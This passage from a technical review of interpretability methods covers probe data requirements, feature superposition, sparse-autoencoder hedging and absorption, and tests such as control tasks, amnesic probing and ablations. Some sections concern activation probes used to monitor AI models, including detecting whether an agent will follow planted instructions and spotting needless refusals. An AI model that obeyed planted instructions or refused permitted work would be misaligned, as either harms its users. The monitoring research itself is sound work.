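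The number of labelled examples may explain part of the difference. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a small probe that reads one layer's last token with a large one that reads every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the small probe has 3,584 weights and the large one has 100,352. On Qwen2.5-32B, the small probe was better at classifying statements as true or false with fewer than about 9,100 examples, and the large one was better with more. The large probe also reads more tokens, so the extra layers may not fully explain its advantage with more examples.

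A less demanding way to combine layers is to train one probe per layer and average their scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026) drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, since guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on balanced data. All six layers passed in its final probes, so the rule made no difference. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts with the best single layer and adds the next only if performance improves. Saving activations from more layers takes more storage. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when training single-layer probes, while Cunningham and colleagues recomputed them for their multi-layer probes.

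### How many examples a probe needs

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUC, so guessing scores 0.5. For the large probe on the truth task, the error in the Qwen2.5 models was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of examples, and B is 3,400. E(N) is the error that remains however many examples there are, and equals 0.15 × N^(−0.22). For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 examples, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. A 72-billion-parameter model reaches 0.18 with only 1,000. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, and B has to be fitted again for each task and family of models.

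These numbers are unusually high because Wu and Wei deliberately made the task hard. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the answer, so a probe could not separate them by topic or style. By contrast, 32 examples were enough for a nearly perfect score on some public datasets about safety.

### Coverage of different situations

Most developers of monitoring probes have few real examples and ask a language model to write more. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied how many of these synthetic examples a probe needs to judge three things: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, each covering a different kind. One of the instruction-following sets, for example,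 contains needless refusals, and another contains replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

Checkervarty trained probes with attention-like pooling on layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models. When the four models were given a description of each kind of conversation, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered AUC by at most 0.02 for the high-stakes probes, at most 0.06 for the harm probes, and between 0.08 and 0.21 for the instruction probes.

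To find out why, Checkervarty estimated the half-gain size, the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. For each kind of test conversation, he compared training on that kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. He also trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on the others. The table gives the medians.

| Target | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, full mixture | Improvement kept without that kind | AUC on other kinds |
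|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

Probes learn each kind of conversation about equally quickly when trained on it alone. The instruction probes need more data because learning to spot a needless refusal does little to help a probe spot a contradicted document, whereas training on high-stakes medical notes also helps a probe recognize high-stakes chats. The ordering was the same on real conversations.

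The title overstates the result somewhat. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction and the other targets with synthetic data and 66% with real data, so other causes still matter. There are only three targets, and for a third of the fitted curves the uncertainty in the half-gain size exceeds a factor of ten. Wu and Wei's results show that difficulty can matter a great deal when the two classes differ by only a few words. The figure of 80 examples also excludes the 290 to 1,908 further labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training.

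The study's most useful product is a way to plan a dataset. A developer lists the K kinds of conversation that the probe should handle, generates some of each, and measures the average AUC, T, of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. The full mixture then needs roughly

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as one kind does. With six kinds and a T of 0.8, the multiplier is 3. The rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 sets of real conversations, but for only 8 of 13 synthetic ones. For the instruction target it was too low on synthetic data, where the measured multiplier was about 5 or 6.

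Adding more examples does not make up for unrealistic ones. The instruction probes levelled off at an AUC of about 0.84 when trained only on synthetic examples of the right kind, but reached nearly 1 with real examples. Showing a few real conversations to the model that wrote the synthetic examples raised the final AUC by up to 0.23, but hardly changed how many examples the probe needed to reach it.

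## Where correlations between internal features break down

A predictor that relies on a correlation can do worse than no predictor once the correlation weakens. In the earlier two-neuron example, each neuron had variance 1, their correlation was 0.8, and the best guess for the unmeasured neuron was 0.8 times the measured one. If a researcher keeps that weight on new data where the correlation is ρ, the average squared error is

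error = 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × ρ

At a correlation of 0.2, the error is 1.32, which is worse than the 1.00 from always guessing the mean.

| Correlation on new data | Error with the old weight | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |

The old weight becomes useless once the correlation has halved. A smaller weight stays useful through a larger drop but is less accurate while the original correlation holds. For example, a weight of 0.4 gives an error of 0.52 at the original correlation and 1.00 at a correlation of 0.2. Ranking inputs is more robust than predicting values, since at a correlation of 0.2 the measured neuron still ranks them slightly better than chance with any positive weight.

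Predictors that subtract one neuron from another can be much more fragile. In the earlier example, subtracting neuron B, which contained only background activity, from neuron A recovered A's feature exactly. Suppose the feature has variance 1 and the background has variance 4. If the correlation between the backgrounds in A and B falls from 1 to 0.9, a change few people would notice, the error rises from 0 to 0.8 and most of the benefit is lost.

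### Features that stop occurring together

"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so a signal for one partly predicts the other. This correlation breaks down in shipping schedules, which mention December without Christmas. The problem shows up as errors clustered on inputs where only one of the two features is present, and as a substantial change in the probe's weights after refitting on the new data.

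Correlations in the training data can also affect how a network stores its features. The older account of superposition comes from the toy models in Elhage et al. (2022), where features are mostly sparse and independent. In this setting, overlap between two feature directions only adds noise. The network keeps the overlaps small and uses a ReLU with a negative bias to remove the remaining noise.

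Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can help when features are correlated. In their models, the reading for feature i, before any bias or ReLU, is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where fᵢ is the feature's value, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. Now suppose two features always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. The signal for each feature is only one half, but the other feature supplies the missing half, so both readings are correct.

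If only the first feature is present, both readings are one half. The network would produce the same activation if only the second were present, so no decoder can tell from the activation which one it is. This ambiguity comes from the same overlap that made the readings accurate when both features were present. More generally, Prieto and colleagues note that interference will line up less well with the signal on test data whose correlations differ from those in training.

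Researchers trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text to study realistic correlations between features. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the autoencoder learned to compress this list into far fewer dimensions and rebuild it. The directions for the months formed a circle, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. The direction for "Christmas" was aligned with the one for "December", so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" when it was present. When all the months appeared without "Christmas", their contributions to its reconstruction nearly cancelled out.

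"Beatles" was the clearest case of dependence on context. This word and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when each was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. When similar surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false positive, so the helpful overlap described by the new account can work together with the filtering described by the old one. A list of unrelated names that included the Beatles would probably be hard for such a model to reconstruct.

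Prieto and colleagues also explain why training might favour helpful overlap. Storing d features separately enough for a ReLU to filter the noise requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting correlated features onto m shared dimensions requires only m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, projection needs a tenth as much, so a penalty on large weights favours it. In their experiments, related words clustered in a model with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added a weight penalty.

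This account is plausible for large language models because they also cluster related features and arrange the months in a circle. But the direct evidence comes from small autoencoders that treat text as an unordered list of words.

### What a linear decoder can recover

Prieto and colleagues define a feature as being in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover its value to a chosen accuracy, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions and an accuracy threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition.

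The earlier example h = f₁ − f₂ is nonlinear in this sense. A linear probe with a cutoff can still detect the first feature whenever the second is absent, because the cutoff supplies the nonlinearity. If the features are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, the probe detects the first feature in 99% of the inputs that contain it. That rate falls to 50% on new data where half of the inputs containing the first feature also contain the second.

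So features that share a dimension because they rarely occur together fail in the opposite way from "December" and "Christmas", with errors appearing when the features start occurring together. Shi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which three features are stored in a plane at angles of 120 degrees and read through a ReLU. One feature alone gives a perfect reading, while two at equal strength each give a reading of half their true value. All three at equal strength cancel out, leaving the same activation as an empty input, so even the best decoder would miss them.

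A decoder that must work for every combination of features needs more dimensions as more features become active. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that the number of dimensions a fixed linear decoder needs grows almost quadratically with the number of active features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features quadruples the dimensions needed for a linear decoder but only doubles those needed for compressed sensing. Both results are worst-case guarantees, so a linear probe for one feature can do well on typical text with far fewer dimensions.

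A researcher needs to look at which features are active together, as well as at their directions, because the arrangement of the directions does not show why features share dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two reasons for sharing. Topics like marine biology and abstract algebra can share dimensions because they rarely appear together, while the days of the week may share them because the model needs to represent their order. The paper illustrates related features with "rock", "paper" and "scissors", whose directions are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that unrelated features can also have.

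Some shared structure does not depend on features occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network's representations of the cities contained a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions in the representations that encoded the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. A proxy based on such structure should be less sensitive to which cities appear together in new data.

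### Hedging

The correlation may also come from the tool that measures the features. A sparse autoencoder with too few latents can merge features that the network stores separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave this effect its name and demonstrated it with two features and a single latent.

The two features have perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first is present in 25% of inputs. In the main case, the second is present in 20% of inputs that contain the first and 10% of inputs that don't. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature.

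Minimizing reconstruction error favors a latent that mixes the two features. If the reconstruction uses the same value for the second feature on every input, the average squared error for that feature is at least 0.1094. If the value can depend on whether the first feature is present, the minimum falls to 0.1075. A latent for the first feature can achieve this by adding a little of the second feature to the reconstruction whenever it fires. It then predicts the second feature from the first, as a regression predicts an unmeasured neuron from a measured one.

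The gain is small, so a strong enough sparsity penalty can outweigh it. Mixing the second feature into the encoder makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain only that feature, which the penalty discourages. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent mixed in some of the second feature with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. A stronger penalty works only for some kinds of correlation, as the table shows.

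| Second feature present, with / without the first | What the latent represents | Does a stronger penalty fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | The first feature only | Not needed |
| 20% / 10% | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| 20% / 0% | The first plus about a quarter as much of the second | No |
| 10% / 20% | The first minus some of the second | No |

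In the third case, the second feature never appears alone, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. In the fourth, subtracting the second feature does not make the latent fire more often either, so the penalty does not discourage either change.

If an autoencoder is hedging, its existing latents change when the dictionary gets wider, because an old latent should lose its share of a merged feature once that feature gets its own latent. To measure this, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. They then compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, calculated how much of the difference lay along the new latents, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

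They applied this test to autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma, they tried dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far more severe with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest dictionaries had some. When they added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

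Hedging can make two properties look more closely related inside the model than they are. For example, a "rel" latent used to measure how often pages contain "rel" links may respond more strongly to pages with style sheets. Comparing two sites that use style sheets differently could then be misleading, even if the model represents "rel" and style sheets separately.

### Absorption

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but can leave gaps in what a general latent detects. Suppose that one latent represents words beginning with S and another represents the word "short". Both could activate on "short", but if the "short" latent's decoder direction also includes the direction for "begins with S", that latent can reconstruct the word alone. With perpendicular directions of equal length, this lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The general latent therefore does not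 fire on "short", though it still fires on "sun" and "snow".

In an example of feature absorption from Chanin and colleagues, a latent seems to track US cities but does not fire on "New York" or "Detroit", which have their own latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily".

The signs of absorption are high precision, misses concentrated on a few words, and another latent that fires on those words. An average score can hide such misses. If "short" makes up 2% of the S-words in the test text, a latent that misses only that word has a recall of 98%. In a report on short selling where "short" makes up 30% of the S-words, its recall is 70%. The correlation between the latent and the property is weaker in the report because the mix of words is different.

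Hedging and absorption call for opposite changes to the dictionary, as the comparison by Chanin and colleagues makes clear.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the latent | It includes part of another feature | It goes silent on special cases |
| Which part of training causes it | The reconstruction error | The sparsity penalty |
| Which features it affects | Any that are correlated | Ones where the specific feature implies the general one |
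| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both change | Only the encoder changes |

Two related faults can also make latents harder to interpret. In feature splitting, an autoencoder might have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. A researcher looking for punctuation would have to add several latents together. In feature composition, it might have a latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle", so neither colour nor shape could be read reliably from a single latent.

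### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to prove that a latent is wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features occur much more often than others. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. Features are also weakly correlated outside and across these hierarchies.

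The five types of autoencoder tested each had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features. The same is probably true of autoencoders for language models. Each latent was matched to the feature whose direction was closest to its own, then tested on how well it detected that feature. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

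This confirms that autoencoders can make poor detectors even when every feature is a direction in the activation space. However, some of the gap of about 0.09 may come from how the cutoffs were set rather than from merged or missing features. The logistic probes used labels and had a separately tuned cutoff for each feature, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

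The evidence for hedging is weaker. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the strength of the correlations, most autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but detected the features slightly less well, as measured by F1. Hedging should produce this pattern, but the effect was small, and they suggest that superposition and the hierarchies, which are an extreme form of correlation, had a larger one. The average F1 also doesn't show whether errors come from hedging or absorption.

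Matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstructions but detected features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their F1 scores fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve the reconstruction.

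The benchmark assigns feature directions without regard to which features occur together. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that a real network may give correlated features similar directions, so a single latent for the whole group could accurately describe what the network stores. Whether a merged latent is a fault therefore depends partly on the network. If a wider dictionary or a supervised probe can separate the features, the original autoencoder was at least partly responsible for merging them. If neither can, the network itself may not distinguish them well.

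### A few very large dimensions

Sometimes a correlation seems strong only because a few dimensions or tokens have much larger values than the rest. For example, two activation vectors might each have 768 entries, with one entry equal to 100 in both vectors and the other 767 drawn independently at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their cosine similarity would be about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, although the vectors have nothing else in common.

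Subtracting each dimension's average over many inputs fixes this example because the large entry is constant, but it does not help if the large dimension varies. Suppose two sets of 768 activations share one dimension with variance 100, and the other 767 dimensions in each set are independent with variance 1. The shared dimension accounts for only 12% of each set's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so with enough inputs the two sets also score 0.93.

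The usual remedy is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which lowers the CKA in this example to about 0.001. Another option is to remove the first few principal components. A large drop after either step means that a few dimensions dominated the original score. Either corrected score can mislead, because rescaling amplifies dimensions that contain only noise, and the model may use the components that the researcher removed. It is better to report the scores before and after correction.

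A single token can make two unrelated neurons look strongly correlated. If both neurons have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on 999 tokens, and both reach 100 on one other token, their correlation over the thousand tokens is about 0.91. Leaving out that token brings the correlation close to zero. A rank correlation uses the order of the activations instead of their size, so one extreme value barely affects it.

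Large variance in a direction is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no apparent function after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 latents for it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. The first token was an exception, so deleting the direction at every token could have been a mistake.

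A component that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and other researchers (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, isolated a component with only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors representing various concepts. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vectors. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, and the result depends on one method of choosing the component.

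Very active latents cause similar problems when researchers look for relationships between latents. Cao and colleagues studied a latent that fired on 20% of tokens, had no clear meaning, and pointed close to the direction of greatest variance. For most of the rarer latents they could interpret, this latent was active whenever the rarer one was. A method that defines a "parent" as a latent active whenever its "child" is would therefore label this latent the parent of many unrelated latents.

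Even a less active latent can look like a parent by accident. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". When they counted every activation above zero, a political latent appeared to be a child of the time latent. They therefore added a second test, in which they train a linear probe to find the child's direction in activation space and check that both latents' decoder directions point towards it. The time latent passed this test as a parent of two related latents, but not of the political one.

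### Nested and hierarchical autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-studied fix for absorption. Their training loss adds up the reconstruction errors for several nested sets of latents, such as the first 128 and the first 512. If the latent for "begins with S" is in the first set and the latent for "short" is not, the first set has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent, so the error increases if the "begins with S" latent does not activate on that word.

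Shi and colleagues compared seven designs with about 65,000 latents on language models and report that Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on five of eight measures. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. Matryoshka autoencoders were also the type that reached an F1 of 0.88 in SynthSAEBench, although they explained less of the variance than most of the others.

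The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders probably depends on the data having common, general features for the first latents to learn. Korznikov and colleagues ran one test on synthetic features that were independent and equally common, in which a standard autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features and a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered only 0.03%. Features in real text are not independent or equally common, but the result is a reason not to assume that Matryoshka autoencoders are better for every dataset.

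The nested design also makes hedging worse, because a set of 128 latents is a very narrow autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by changing the weight given to the inner sets during training. In a toy example with one general feature and three special cases, hedging occurred when the inner set had a high weight, and absorption occurred when its weight was zero. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled out, and the autoencoder represented all four features almost perfectly.

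Perfect cancellation is unlikely in a language model, where the best balance differs between features. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with five nested sets on Gemma-2-2B, weighting each set at a fixed fraction of the next larger one. At a fraction of about 0.75, the smallest set has 32% of the weight of the largest. This setting improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both the ordinary and the equally weighted Matryoshka designs, and absorption remained low.

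They also reported a gain on a test of whether removing latents damages particular probes without affecting others, but on a similar test, larger weights for the inner sets scored better. Chanin later audited these benchmarks and advised against using either test, partly because their scores can fall as an autoencoder trains for longer. The probing results are therefore better evidence for this fix.

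Cao and colleagues instead built the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent in their Tree SAE either stands alone or has a parent, and a child can fire only if its parent does. If a "short" latent has "begins with S" as its parent, the parent must fire on the word whenever the child does. As in the nested design, the upper levels of the tree also have to reconstruct the activations without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents with more left to explain.

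On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations better. Tree SAEs were slightly more likely to combine separate features into one latent. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they represented different special cases. Tree SAEs also found more parent-child pairs that passed both of Cao and colleagues' tests.

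Because the structure is rigid, more latents never fire than in the other designs. Some of the remaining parent-child pairs have unrelated meanings. The benchmarks did not measure hedging, which should also affect the upper levels of a tree because they have to reconstruct the activations with relatively few latents. GPT-2 small is a small model from 2019, so we don't yet know how well the method works on current ones.

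## Testing a proxy before relying on it

A high score on held-out examples does not by itself justify using a probe as a proxy, because correlations like these can break down. Controls are the easiest further test, since they only require fitting more probes. Interventions are harder because they require changing activations while the model runs. Using the probe to raise alarms also requires setting a threshold and checking whether the probe's classifications stay the same when the model runs on different settings.

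### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on labels that they could only memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and subtracted:

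selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real tags equally well. But the large network also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's activations separate parts of speech. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

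A probe passes this test if it does well on the real labels and much worse on the random ones. If it does well on both, the activations may represent the property, but the score isn't evidence that they do. Barez and colleagues still present this gap, called selectivity, as a baseline for probes in their 2026 review.

The control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this reduces the task to fairly trivial memorisation, unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. A low control score can therefore mean that the activations make words hard to identify, rather than that the probe is bad at memorising. Selectivity is most useful for comparing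 probes on the same activations, and less reliable for comparing layers or models.

Random tags for words also don't help if the suspected shortcut is something else, such as position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states lead to success on a task. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by identifying the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made it random which states were labelled successful. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels within groups that share a length, topic or source tests for those shortcuts in the same way.

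### Text-only and untrained baselines

A model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has read, so they contain no more information about a label than the text does. A perfect text classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real classifiers aren't perfect, so the useful comparison is between the probe and a good classifier that sees only the text the model has read so far.

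Gao (2026) made this comparison on four tasks in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The text-only classifier for the first task used word statistics. For the other three, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the same text. The table gives AUCs.

| What the classifier predicts | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
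| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Activations predicted high-stakes situations with an AUC of 0.945, but word statistics reached 0.940, so the first score alone is weak evidence about the model's internal state. Adding activations to the text classifier still helped. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it raised the share of high-stakes situations caught from 38% to 64%. Gao found a reliable gain from adding activations on the first two tasks but not on the two agent tasks, where the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

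The other baseline is a probe refitted on the same network with random weights. It is needed because random layers can make a task easier for a linear probe, as they did for handwritten digits. If the probe scores much better on the trained model, training made the property easier to read. If the scores are similar, the probe may still be a good detector, but its score isn't evidence that the model learned the property. For probes on sparse autoencoder latents, the equivalent baseline is a random autoencoder.

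### Removing the information

Controls can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from the activations and running the rest of the model without it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction it uses from every activation vector. For a direction ŵ of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.
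3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the cleaned vectors and measure how its output changes.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions, because removing any large part of a vector does damage.

They applied this to BERT's final 768-entry vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, it was right about 94% of the time.

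| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information damages the model's word prediction far more than removing random directions does, so part of speech clearly passes the test. The start of a phrase clearly fails, because the model predicts words just as accurately without it, even though a probe can detect it well. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal, though six is a small sample.

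The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 directions leaves the model nearly useless whichever directions are removed. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct value of the property, trained the final layer to use it, and checked whether accuracy recovered. It recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those directions must have removed other information too.

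A finding of "not used" also applies only to the conditions of the test. In the results above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the start-of-phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but removing the information no longer improved accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

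### When an ablation fails because of a spare copy

A model may need a piece of information even if its behaviour doesn't change when the one direction a probe uses is removed, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Many researchers remove only that direction and wrongly conclude from unchanged behaviour that the model doesn't need the information. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second entry with no loss of accuracy. The model's behaviour stays the same if it also reads the second entry, but collapses if it reads only the first, even though the information is still there.

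The remedy is to fit a new probe after the ablation. Its score determines how to interpret the change in behaviour.

| | New probe still works | New probe is at chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour unchanged** | The model may be using another copy | Good evidence that the model doesn't need the information at this layer |
| **Behaviour much worse than with random directions** | The model depends on this direction, but the information remains | Good evidence that the model needs the information |

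Jiang tested small sequence models, including transformers and a newer design called Mamba, on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, tracking the result of a series of permutations, and counting open brackets. After one direction was removed, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

For bits and permutations, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. When Jiang kept removing directions, as in amnesic probing, nine of the ten combinations of model and task lost 78% to 98% of that accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Testing only one direction would have suggested that the models didn't use the information.

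In one run, the model did not use the odd-or-even value. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe for that value was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but the model still solved the task well. In bracket counting, by contrast, removing one direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while a new probe read the count as well as before.

Full erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy could survive. In larger pretrained models, erasing even 256 directions usually didn't bring the probe down to chance. The damage was still large (71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task, against about 2% or less for random directions), but these figures are only a lower bound on the damage from full erasure.

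The layer chosen for an ablation also affects the result. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket counts performed best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who ablates only the layer where the probe performs best could easily underestimate how much the model uses the information. Some libraries also normalise the last layer's activations before returning them, while an ablation edits them before normalisation, so the probe and the ablation act on different vectors at that layer.

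### Changing the signal

Setting a signal to a chosen value tests a more specific prediction than removing it does. If a latent controls the use of adjectives, turning it up should produce more or fewer adjectives. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using small transformers trained on artificial languages, where they knew exactly which variables generated the text.

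In a language of arithmetic expressions, one sparse-autoencoder latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed to finish. Menon and colleagues set it to its maximum, to zero, and to minus its maximum. If this latent controlled when the model stopped, setting it to its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. In the examples they show, the model had 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions left, and it wrote exactly that many at every setting. In a simple fragment of English, changing the latent for adjectives had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the model wrote or on whether its sentences were grammatical.

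The latents clearly cannot be used to control the model's behaviour. Menon and colleagues conclude that they are only correlated with the variables. This may be right, but the model could also hold the count in several latents and be unaffected by a change to one. They did not report a refitted probe, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) give an example of a proxy passing such a test. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, they looked for the units that determine whether an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, uses a singular or plural verb. They trained a mask to select which of 1,300 units to change and what values to give them, penalising both the number of units changed and any change in the model's other predictions. Changing about five units at the subject of the sentence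 flipped the verb in 89% of cases.

Changing about three units at every word flipped the target prediction in 99% of cases, but disturbed the other predictions more than twice as much. Without the penalty for side effects, the disturbance was over six times as large. An intervention that changes the intended behaviour is therefore weak evidence if the researcher hasn't checked what else changed. The search also found more than one set of units. Over 25 repeat runs, it chose the same three units every time and three others in only 32% to 56% of runs.

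### Is a small set enough?

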